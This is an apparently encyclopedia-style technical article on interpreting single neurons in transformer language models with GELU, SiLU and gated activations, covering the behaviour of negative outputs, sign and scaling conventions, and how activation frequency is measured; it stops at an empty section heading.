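# Interpreting neurons in networks with GELU and SiLU activations

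## Neurons, activation functions and the habit of reading the highest activations

Interpreting a neuron means trying to work out what a single unit in a neural network responds to and how that response affects the network's output. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks from their weights and internal values. Many of its tools date from networks whose neurons used ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input. Most language models now use GELU or SiLU instead. Their graphs look almost the same as ReLU's, but a negative input produces a small negative output, and many models also multiply the result by a second number that can be positive or negative. Researchers have mostly kept the old tools, and judging whether they were right to do so requires both arithmetic and experiments.

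### What one neuron does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer holds one long vector for each token, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token's vector separately. MLP layers hold most of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, counted 8d² parameters in each MLP layer and 4d² in each attention layer, where d is the length of the vector.

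An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream x (after a normalisation step) with its input weights w_in and adds a constant b, which gives a single number, the pre-activation z. It applies the activation function f to z, and the result is the neuron's activation. It then adds its output weights w_out, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. The whole contribution is

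f(w_in · x + b) · w_out

and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant vector. So the input weights pick the direction that the neuron measures, the output weights fix the direction that it writes, and the activation function settles how much. There are a great many of these units. Pythia, a family of research models from the group EleutherAI, has 12,288 neurons in its 70-million-parameter version and 524,288 in the version with 6.9 billion.

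The usual reason for studying single neurons rather than arbitrary directions in a layer is that the activation function makes neurons special. Without it, one could rotate the vector of hidden values and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing what the network computes, so no single coordinate would have a particular meaning. The activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which breaks this symmetry and gives the layer what researchers call a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on Pythia, which uses GELU. For two-word terms such as "social security", it compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive coordinates after a random mixing of the same neurons. The unmixed neurons predicted the terms better, so the case for studying neurons individually does not depend on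 ReLU.

### From ReLU to GELU and SiLU

The three functions are:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic sigmoid

ReLU, GELU and SiLU each multiply their input z by a factor between 0 and 1. In ReLU the factor is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, while in GELU and SiLU it rises smoothly as z increases. The formula z · σ(βz) gives SiLU at β = 1, closely approximates GELU at β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows.

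Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, arrived at GELU from dropout, a training technique that sets neurons to zero at random. They made the probability depend on the neuron's own input, so that z is kept with probability Φ(z) and otherwise set to zero. The average of these outcomes, z · Φ(z), is GELU. Its gains over ReLU were consistent but small: 7.89% error against 8.16% on a standard image-classification task, and 12.57% against 12.67% on tagging parts of speech in tweets. They also named the SiLU, which in their tests did worse than GELU and usually better than ReLU. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used an automated search over candidate formulas to find z · σ(βz), which they called Swish. Many papers still use that name for SiLU.

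*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU: smooth gradients near zero, better measured performance, and an end to "dying" units. A ReLU neuron dies when its pre-activation is negative on every training input. ReLU's slope is zero there, so the training algorithm has no signal for changing the neuron's weights, and the neuron can stay inactive permanently. GELU and SiLU have some slope on the negative side, so the neuron can still recover.

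The evidence on performance is thinner than the near-universal switch would suggest. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, once with each function, and got very similar results. Where GELU or SiLU came out slightly ahead, they argue, ReLU can catch up with slightly longer training. (They wanted ReLU back, because its zeros save computation.)

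### Gated layers

Gating changed the neuron more than smoothness did. In a gated layer each neuron has two sets of weights on the input side. The gate weights w_gate produce a gate value, which goes through SiLU or GELU. The input weights w_in produce a linear value, which goes through nothing. The neuron's activation is the product of the two results, and its contribution to the residual stream is

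SiLU(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

This version is called SwiGLU, and replacing SiLU with GELU gives GEGLU. Because the linear value can be large with either sign, a gated neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of w_out to the residual stream, even if the gate uses ReLU.

Both versions come from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). Shazeer trained transformers of equal size, using the same amount of computation, to fill in missing stretches of text. The scores below are log-perplexity on held-out text at the end of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

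| Activation function | Plain layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |

Within either column, the choice of function changes the score by at most about 0.01. Gating lowers it by 0.03 to 0.05. A gated layer with no activation function, which simply multiplies two linear values, scored 1.648, better than every plain layer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) later re-tested many proposed changes to the transformer and found that most did not help, but that SwiGLU and GEGLU did, without reducing speed.

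No one has a good explanation of why gated layers work well. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence" in 2020, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. The design history therefore can't be used to infer what a strongly negative activation is for. Gating also changes the number of neurons. A gated layer has three weight matrices where a plain one has two, so Shazeer cut the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. A gated model therefore has fewer neurons than a plain model of the same size, and each neuron has three weight vectors instead of two.

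Papers use different names for the matrices. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the labels common in model code, while *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) uses labels closer to the symbols above.

| Role in a gated layer | Shazeer | Model code | Gerstner and Schütze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the gate value | W | Gate-Proj | W_gate |
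| Gives the linear value | V | Up-Proj | W_in |
| Writes to the residual stream | W₂ | Down-Proj | W_out |

The word "up" causes the most confusion. In a plain GELU model such as Pythia, the "up" matrix feeds the activation function. In Llama, the gate matrix does that, and "up" refers to the linear value. Kong and colleagues warn about this difference in naming. A reader who compares "up-projection neurons" across the two kinds of model is comparing different quantities.

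Among well-known open model families, OPT uses ReLU. Pythia, Falcon and MPT use GELU in plain layers. Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 and OLMo use SwiGLU, as did Google's PaLM, and Gemma uses GEGLU. Papers sometimes list Llama as a SiLU model, which correctly describes the gate but omits the multiplication.

### Reading a neuron from its top examples

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Geva and colleagues did this for a 16-layer ReLU model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose 160 neurons, ten at random from each layer, and computed each neuron's activation on every sentence prefix in the training set. Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations for each neuron and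 described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

Every neuron studied had at least one identifiable pattern in the passages that activated it most, and the average was 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of these passages fitted at least one pattern. For example, one neuron in the first layer had top passages ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the last layer had top passages about television shows, with no wording in common. Word-level patterns like the first were most common in layers 1 to 9, and topical patterns like the second were most common in the layers above.

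The output weights gave a partial check. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's output weights into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top word with the word that followed the neuron's top example. In the upper layers the two agreed for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers agreement was close to zero.

There is a sound argument for using this procedure on ReLU neurons. When the pre-activation is negative, the activation is exactly zero and the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, so an interpreter can ignore those inputs without missing anything the neuron did. When the pre-activation is positive, the neuron only ever adds a positive multiple of w_out. That multiple grows in proportion to the pre-activation, so the passages with the highest activations are also the ones on which the neuron had the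 largest direct effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 96% to 97% of activations in OPT models are exactly zero, which means that an average neuron in those models is active on only three or four tokens in a hundred.

The same count found 1% zeros in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B. Mirzadeh and colleagues then switched both models to ReLU and trained them on another 30 billion tokens. Zeros rose to 94% in Falcon and 62% in Llama, while average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell by 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points. Evidently, a network can be trained to work without its small negative outputs with only a small loss of accuracy. This doesn't show whether the original network used them, since the extra training could have led it to compute the same things another way.

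Even with ReLU, top examples show where a neuron is strongest but are a poor sample of everything it responds to. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. The average neuron was therefore active on 10% to 50% of inputs, but the annotators saw only 25 examples for each neuron.

### How the habit carried over

Kong and colleagues write that neuron studies generally define what a neuron represents by the inputs that give it high positive pre-activations, and they trace this practice to ReLU networks. Researchers kept it, with little discussion, when networks adopted other activation functions. Neuroscope, a website Neel Nanda built in 2022, displays the top activations of every neuron in a range of models. Gerstner and Schütze point out that such tools assume plain activation functions, often implicitly.

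Hendrycks and Gimpel noted in 2016 that GELU can output negative values, and suggested that its curvature might help a network approximate complicated functions. Ramachandran and colleagues plotted the pre-activations of a trained image network and found a large share between −5 and 0, where Swish dips below zero. They took this as a sign that the dip was important. This is weak evidence, because many inputs can fall in that range without later layers using the outputs.

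The clearest statement of the carried-over view is in the question-and-answer appendix to Gurnee and colleagues' study of Pythia. They write that many of their intuitions about what MLP layers might be computing involve thinking of GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". They add that GELU works better in practice, perhaps only because it is easier to train. They also speculate that its "bowl", the roughly quadratic stretch near zero, may let a model express more complex functions, and they say they would be excited to see case studies. The passage does not mention negative activations, though readers sometimes take it as an invitation to study them, and a mechanism that used the bowl would very likely involve them.

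Their example shows what the approximation leaves out. To detect two features together, they suggest a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are each 1 if their feature is present and 0 if not. The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. With GELU in the same formula, the output is about 0.84 for both features, 0 for one, and −0.16 for neither. Any later computation that uses this output therefore receives different values for one feature and for none.

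Gurnee and colleagues often plotted pre-activations in their histograms to show the negative range, which GELU would otherwise compress into a spike near zero. But when they tested a neuron by removing it, they set its activation to 0, the value of a ReLU neuron that is off. Removing one neuron that was active on French text raised loss on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Setting the activation to 0 removes positive and negative activations together, so the experiment cannot show which of them the model needed.

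### Neurons with several meanings

Another difficulty, which arises with any activation function, is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. If a layer has to detect far more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must help detect several. The small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed both polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons, and large networks also have both, often within one layer.

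Polysemanticity makes top examples misleading for reasons unrelated to sign. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron responds to German words.

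Such cases led many researchers to give up on neurons and train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is unclear how much this helps. Gerstner and Schütze cite several studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did not always beat simpler baselines, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ordinary neurons are almost as interpretable.

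The move away from ReLU has left an older problem unsolved and added new ones. The negative region may carry information that later layers use, as Kong and colleagues report for grammar in a small set of neurons, or it may mostly be a side effect of functions that engineers chose because they train well. If it does carry information, a list of top-activating examples may describe only one side of a neuron. It is also unclear which units deserve study, since a mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and any number of other directions that could be examined.

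## What GELU and SiLU do with negative inputs

GELU and SiLU differ most from ReLU within a few units of zero. Further out on either side they approach it, GELU quickly and SiLU more slowly:

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.072 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
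| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

Neither smooth function rises all the way. As z increases from −4, both first fall, reach a minimum, and only then climb. This happens because each is a product of z and a factor between 0 and 1. Moving left from zero, z grows in size while the factor shrinks, and past a certain point the factor shrinks faster. SiLU has its minimum of about −0.278 at z = −1.278, and GELU has its minimum of about −0.170 at z = −0.752. (SiLU's two numbers differ by exactly 1. Its slope is σ(z) · [1 + z(1 − σ(z))], which is zero when z − zσ(z) = −1, so the minimum value zσ(z) equals z + 1.)

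In the formula z · σ(βz), raising β makes σ(βz) switch from 0 to 1 more sharply, so the dip becomes narrower and shallower. Its width and depth shrink by the same proportion because the formula equals SiLU(βz)/β. At β = 1.702, the value that Sabih, Hannig and Teich use for GELU in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026), the minimum is −0.164 at z = −0.751, close to the true GELU values.

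### Bounded and ambiguous outputs

In a plain layer, a neuron can subtract at most 0.17 times its output weights with GELU, or 0.28 times with SiLU, but it can add any multiple of them. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the input line into three ranges. For positive z, the output rises with z and lies between z/2 and z. Between the input that gives the minimum output and zero, the output is negative and still rises with z. Below that input, the output stays between its minimum value and zero.

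Negative outputs can still matter even though each one is bounded, because a layer has thousands of neurons and many can be negative at once. If pre-activations followed a standard normal distribution, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Gimpel had in mind for GELU, the average GELU output would be 0.681 for positive inputs and −0.117 for negative inputs. The average for negative inputs would be about a sixth as large in magnitude.

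The dip also makes negative outputs ambiguous, because every value between the minimum and zero comes from two different negative pre-activations. SiLU gives about −0.19 at both z = −0.5 and z = −2.5, and GELU gives about −0.154 at both −0.5 and −1.05. If a plain GELU neuron's inputs are sorted by activation, the bottom of the list therefore holds inputs with pre-activations near −0.75. The inputs that point most strongly against w_in have activations close to zero, so they appear higher up, next to inputs whose pre-activations are close to zero. Finding them requires sorting by pre-activation.

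### An even part and a linear part

All three functions obey a simple identity. Write f(z) = z · g(z), where g is the factor between 0 and 1. For each of them g(−z) = 1 − g(z), because the normal and logistic curves are symmetric around zero, and ReLU's step is too. (At z = 0 itself the output is 0 whatever the factor.) So

f(−z) = −z · (1 − g(z)) = f(z) − z

and therefore f(z) − f(−z) = z. The table confirms it: SiLU gives 0.731 at 1 and −0.269 at −1, and the difference is 1.

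Any function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when z does, and an even part, which doesn't. The odd part is half of f(z) − f(−z). For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, this is the same linear function, z/2, so the three differ only in the even part, e(z) = z · (g(z) − ½). For ReLU, the even part is |z|/2.

| Size of z | ReLU, even part | GELU, even part | SiLU, even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
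| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.36 |

At |z| = 1, a neuron's activation is the even part plus or minus 0.5. With ReLU that gives 1 or 0, with GELU 0.84 or −0.16, and with SiLU 0.73 or −0.27. The sign of the pre-activation z determines whether the 0.5 is added or subtracted, while the even part depends only on the size of z. An odd function such as tanh has no even part, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. SiLU is closer to odd than GELU, and GELU is closer than ReLU. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the even part sign-blind and uses its values at z = 1 to explain how much removing magnitudes harmed different image classifiers.

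The comparison at z = 1 changes with the size of the input. SiLU's even part is a quarter of ReLU's at z = 0.5 and nine tenths at z = 3. A SiLU neuron whose pre-activations stay small behaves almost like the linear function z/2, so positive and negative inputs of equal size produce nearly opposite outputs, while one with large pre-activations behaves much like a ReLU neuron. How misleading it is to interpret a neuron as if it used ReLU therefore depends on the range of its pre-activations, which can't be determined from its activation function alone.

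Because of this identity, reversing the signs of a plain-layer neuron's input weights and constant, while keeping its output weights, changes its contribution from f(z) · w_out to f(z) · w_out − z · w_out, a purely linear change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and calls functions with this property "even-linear", with ReLU as an example. If the linear terms of a group of neurons cancel, reversing the whole group leaves the network's function unchanged. A trained network is unlikely to meet that condition exactly, so in practice the positive side of a plain neuron is a real feature of it, which is not the case in a gated layer.

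### Negative gates and large activations

A gated layer multiplies the output of GELU or SiLU by an unbounded linear value, so the lower bound on the function's output does not apply to the activation.

If a SwiGLU neuron has a gate value of −1.278, SiLU gives −0.278. With a linear value of 10, the neuron's activation is −2.78, nearly as large in magnitude as the 2.86 that results from a gate value of 3 and a linear value of 1. A histogram of the gate's output alone would show the first neuron as almost off.

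The gate value and the linear value can each have either sign, which makes four sign combinations. The last column of this table uses a gate value of 1.278 or −1.278 and a linear value of 10 or −10. (SiLU(1.278) is 1.000, since by the identity it equals 1.278 − 0.278.)

| Gate value | Linear value | Sign of the activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | 10.0 |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | −10.0 |
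| Negative | Positive | Negative | −2.78 |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 2.78 |

With a ReLU gate, the last two rows would be zero, so their activations come from the smooth function. The large negative activations in the second row come from gating itself. Two quite different combinations can produce an activation of either sign, so the sign isn't enough to identify which one produced it.

The last two rows matter less as the gate value becomes more negative. Since σ(−g) = e^(−g) · σ(g), the linear value in a SiLU neuron must be e^g times larger at a gate value of −g than at +g to produce an activation of the same size. That is 2.7 times larger at g = 1, 7.4 times at g = 2 and 55 times at g = 4. For GELU, the same ratios are 5.3, 43 and more than 30,000. In a GEGLU model such as Gemma, negative gate values are likely to produce noticeable activations only between about −2 and 0. The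 range is wider in SwiGLU models such as Llama.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a case of the third combination in the last layer of OLMo-7B. The neuron's output weights, w_out, point away from the word "again". On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate value is weakly negative and the linear value is positive. The activation is therefore negative, so the neuron subtracts a multiple of w_out, which raises the score of "again". Under ReLU, the neuron would contribute nothing there. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because they expected it to be interpretable, and they inferred its role from weights and recorded activations. They did not test the model with the effect removed, so the case shows that the mechanism occurs but not how much the model depends on it.

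### Which signs are conventions

Reverse both w_in and w_out in a gated neuron. The linear value changes sign, the activation changes sign with it, and so does the direction that the activation multiplies:

SiLU(w_gate · x) · (−w_in · x) · (−w_out) = SiLU(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

This reversal leaves the neuron's contribution to the residual stream unchanged for every input. Two models that differ only in this way would give identical outputs, but the neuron's top-activating examples in one model would be its lowest-activating examples in the other.

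The neuron still adds w_out on some inputs and subtracts it on others, but which case gets the positive sign is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out swaps the first row of the sign table with the second, and the third with the fourth, so a label such as "positive gate, negative linear value" is meaningful only if the signs of w_in and w_out are specified. If training starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, as is usual, nothing in the architecture makes a gated neuron's positive activations more important than its negative ones.

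The sign of the gate value is not a convention. Reversing w_gate replaces SiLU(g) by SiLU(g) − g, which changes what the neuron does.

The size of a gated neuron's activation is also partly a matter of convention. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying w_in by any non-zero number c and dividing w_out by c does not change the layer's output. The reversal above is the case c = −1. With c = 10, the activation of −2.78 becomes −27.8, but the neuron's contribution to the output stays the same. Ranking different neurons by raw activation is therefore unsafe unless it also accounts for the length of w_out.

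*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) states that you can multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights by any positive number and divide its output weights by the same number without changing the network's function, but that the same change to a plain GELU neuron alters the function. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) adds that the gate weights of SwiGLU can't be rescaled this way either, because doubling SiLU's input doesn't double its output.

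| Neuron | Change that leaves its contribution the same |
|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | Multiply w_in and the constant b by a positive c, divide w_out by c |
| Plain GELU or SiLU | None of this kind |
| Gated (SwiGLU, GEGLU) | Multiply w_in by any non-zero c, divide w_out by c, leave w_gate alone |

Forgetting such a convention can cause large errors, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows for coordinates of the residual stream rather than for neurons. In models that normalise the residual stream vector by its overall size without subtracting its mean, reversing the sign of any coordinate leaves the output unchanged if the surrounding weights are adjusted to match. Sweeney reordered the coordinates of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reversed the signs of about half of them, and tried to recover the original order from recorded activations.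 Matching coordinates by their highest positive correlation recovered just under 50% of them, while matching by absolute correlation recovered them all.

### Linear regions and their smooth counterpart

Interpreters have also relied on ReLU neurons being piecewise linear. The equation w_in · x + b = 0 defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the input space in two. A ReLU neuron outputs w_in · x + b on the positive side and zero on the negative side.

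A layer of neurons creates many such boundaries, which divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Two neurons with crossing boundaries make four regions: both on, only the first on, only the second on, and both off. Within one region the set of active neurons doesn't change, so the layer reduces to a single matrix and a constant vector. Later layers subdivide the regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) labels each region with a list of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. The labels of neighbouring regions differ in one entry, so the layer usually applies similar matrices in both. This structure allows exact statements of the form "for all inputs in this region, the network computes this linear function". *λ-GELU* (2026) points out that several interpretability methods, and verification programs such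 as Reluplex and Marabou, depend on this structure. The paper proposes training GELU networks with an adjustable sharpness so that they can move towards ReLU afterwards.

Networks with GELU or SiLU have no such regions. A plain layer computes

W_out · D(x) · (W_in x + b)

plus a constant, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's factor. With ReLU the factors are zeros and ones and stay constant within a region. With a smooth function they change whenever the pre-activations change, and neither GELU nor SiLU is exactly straight over any interval, however short.

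In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) showed that a SiLU neuron blends the two linear pieces that a ReLU neuron keeps in separate regions. The blend depends on how far the input is from the boundary between those regions. ReLU outputs the larger of two functions, 0 and z. Suppose each function instead gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Then z gets the probability e^z / (e^z + e^0), which is σ(z), and 0 gets the rest. The weighted average is z · σ(z), which is SiLU. Their framework also has a parameter that varies the weighting from ReLU's all-or-nothing selection to a fixed equal blend. The equal blend gives z/2, the linear part that ReLU, GELU and SiLU share.

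Göring and colleagues observe that GELU and SiLU preserve sign, so a plain neuron's activation still shows which side of its hyperplane the input is on. Black and colleagues had already used this in GPT-2 small, which uses GELU. They reduced the pre-activations to ones and zeros and grouped tokens with similar codes. This produced recognisable clusters, such as "http" with "https" in early layers and different terms for groups of patients in medical trials in later ones.

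But the side of the boundary determines less than it does with ReLU, where it fixes the neuron's factor exactly. With a smooth function, it only fixes whether the factor is above or below one half. SiLU's factor is almost the same at z = −0.1 (0.475) as at z = 0.1 (0.525), on the other side of the boundary, but it is only 0.018 at z = −4, on the same side as −0.1. Recognisable clusters show that the codes carry meaning, but not how much meaning the distances carry.

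Gating adds a complication unrelated to smoothness. Even with a ReLU gate, the activation on the active side is the product of two linear functions, which is quadratic, so the layer isn't linear there. Each gated neuron also has two hyperplanes, one where the gate value is zero and one where the linear value is zero. If they cross, they divide the space into four regions, one for each combination of signs.

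### Why neurons remain special

The case for studying neurons one at a time rests on the activation function acting on each neuron separately, so the loss of exact linear regions doesn't weaken it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) contains a proof that covers smooth functions too.

Suppose one could mix a layer's pre-activations z with an invertible matrix A, apply f to each coordinate, and get the same result as applying f first and then some matrix B. The mixed coordinates would then be as good a description of the layer as the neurons. Differentiating the i-th coordinate of this equation with respect to z_j gives

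f′(a_i1 z_1 + … + a_in z_n) · a_ij = b_ij · f′(z_j)

Suppose that row i of A had two non-zero entries, a_ij and a_ik. If z_k varies while z_j stays fixed, the right side stays the same but the left side changes, because the slope of f is not constant. This is a contradiction, so every row of A has just one non-zero entry, and A can only reorder and rescale the neurons. The argument requires only that the slope vary somewhere, whether it jumps at a corner, as ReLU's does, or changes gradually. The functions differ only in the rescaling they permit, which is any positive factor for ReLU and none for GELU.

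Experiments also suggest this, although few of them use GELU or SiLU. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in an image network lined up with a labelled visual concept, then rotated the layer and counted again. In a network with ReLU at that point, the count fell as the rotation grew. It didn't fall in two networks without an activation function there, though those networks had far fewer such units to begin with. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested tanh, a smooth function, in small image autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input), applying it along a set of directions that differed from the standard axes. After training, the representations clustered around both ends of those directions and not around the standard axes. So applying an activation function along a direction makes that direction special, even when the function is smooth.

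A special set of axes isn't necessarily meaningful or the same in every model. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that networks can't simply use a rotated version of their neurons, but that networks trained from different starting points don't develop matching neurons.

The argument extends to gated layers, where multiplying each gate by its own linear value would single out the neurons even if the gate had no activation function. In a plain layer, the architecture distinguishes both the axis and its positive direction, because the permitted changes never swap a neuron's positive and negative ends. In a gated layer, the permitted changes include reversing an axis, so only the data can show whether either end deserves more attention.

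## Recording which texts drive a neuron, sign by sign

To find out how often a trained neuron's inputs are negative, and which texts make them negative, researchers have to run the model on a large body of text and log each neuron's values. In a ReLU network the log can be very simple, because it only has to record whether each value is zero.

### On and off in a ReLU model

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded when neurons activated in the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. With ReLU, "activated" simply means non-zero. They used more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, forum posts and other text, and many neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network.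 Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons activated less often.

Voita and colleagues point out that a neuron that stayed off for 20 million tokens might still respond to something rarer. But the count of dead neurons is exact for the logged text, where deleting all of them would not change the model's outputs.

The same on/off record was enough to identify what some living neurons respond to. Neurons called token detectors come on for one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. A neuron counted as a token detector if it came on at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of the times it was on. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Other neurons come on only within certain ranges of positions, such as the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text is about.

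Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons for single words and neurons for position in GPT-2, which uses GELU, so both kinds occur outside ReLU networks. The single-word neurons were mostly in the first two layers and the position neurons mostly in the first three. GPT-2 has no exact equivalent of dead neurons, because GELU outputs zero only when the pre-activation is exactly zero.

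### Rare positive spikes in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur when the same model is trained from different random starting weights. They ran five such copies of GPT-2 medium on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it best. They subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, then averaged the differences over the other copies. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5, and 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in a small Pythia model.

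Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons had a large negative constant b, so their average pre-activation was strongly negative and their pre-activations exceeded zero on fewer tokens. The distributions of their pre-activations also had very high skew, with a long tail on the positive side, and very high kurtosis, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution has. A typical universal neuron's pre-activation is therefore below zero most of the time and occasionally far above it, so reading the highest activations works well for such a neuron, even with GELU.

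Reading a neuron's top texts works less well for non-universal neurons, which make up at least 95% of neurons in all three models. They usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the values for a normal distribution. (A Wasserstein neuron is one whose distribution departs markedly from that shape.) These neurons have no separate cluster of high values, so their top texts are just the far end of a continuous range, with no clear point at which to stop reading.

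The selection method may exaggerate the contrast. A few large values can dominate a correlation, and GELU's large outputs are all positive. If the correlations used GELU's outputs, as the paper's definition of an activation implies, two neurons that agreed only in their small negative outputs would have been unlikely to correlate above 0.5. The search would then mostly find neurons with positive spikes, even if other kinds of neurons also recurred between the copies.

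### When a neuron counts as active

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as active when its activation was above zero. For ReLU this is the same as being non-zero, but GELU outputs can also be negative. A pre-activation of 0.25 gives an output of 0.15, and one of −0.75 gives −0.17. Under this rule, only the first counts as active, although the second changes the residual stream more.

The obvious alternative is a threshold on the size of the output, and the result then depends heavily on the threshold. For a neuron whose pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the share of tokens on which it is active would be:

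| Rule for "active" | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Output is not zero | 50% | 100% |
| Output is above zero | 50% | 50% |
| Output is larger than 0.1 in size | 46% | 77% |
| Output is larger than 0.2 in size | 42% | 37% |

Raising the threshold on absolute activation from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes the activation frequency for ReLU but halves it for GELU, because GELU's negative outputs never go below −0.17 and the higher threshold excludes them all. An activation frequency from a GELU or SiLU model therefore means little without the rule used to count a neuron as active.

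"Dead" is harder still to define. A GELU neuron whose pre-activation always lies between −1 and −0.5 is dead by the sign rule, because its pre-activation is never positive. But its output is always between −0.170 and −0.154, so it adds almost the same vector to the residual stream at every token. Deleting the neuron would change the model, though replacing its output with the average would change very little. A GELU neuron whose pre-activation is always below −4 is dead for practical purposes. With SiLU, the output at −4 is still −0.07, so the cut-off would have to be lower.

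One way round the problem is to measure how much a neuron varies. To test whether a neuron responds to a property such as "the token contains a digit", Gurnee and colleagues computed

1 − [(1 − β) · σ₀² + β · σ₁²] / σ²

where β is the share of tokens with the property, σ² is the variance of the neuron's activation over all tokens, and σ₁² and σ₀² are its variances over tokens with and without the property. The result is 1 if the property fully determines the activation and 0 if it makes no difference to the average. No threshold is needed. Large positive activations still contribute most of the variance, though, so the measure says little about the negative side.

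In a gated layer, multiplying w_in by a positive number and dividing w_out by the same number changes the size of the activation but not the neuron's contribution to the layer's output. A threshold would therefore have to apply to the activation multiplied by the length of w_out. The signs of the gate value and the linear value don't change under this rescaling, and counting them doesn't require a cut-off. However, a gate value of −0.01 counts the same as one of −1.3, which has far more effect.

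### Four lists instead of one

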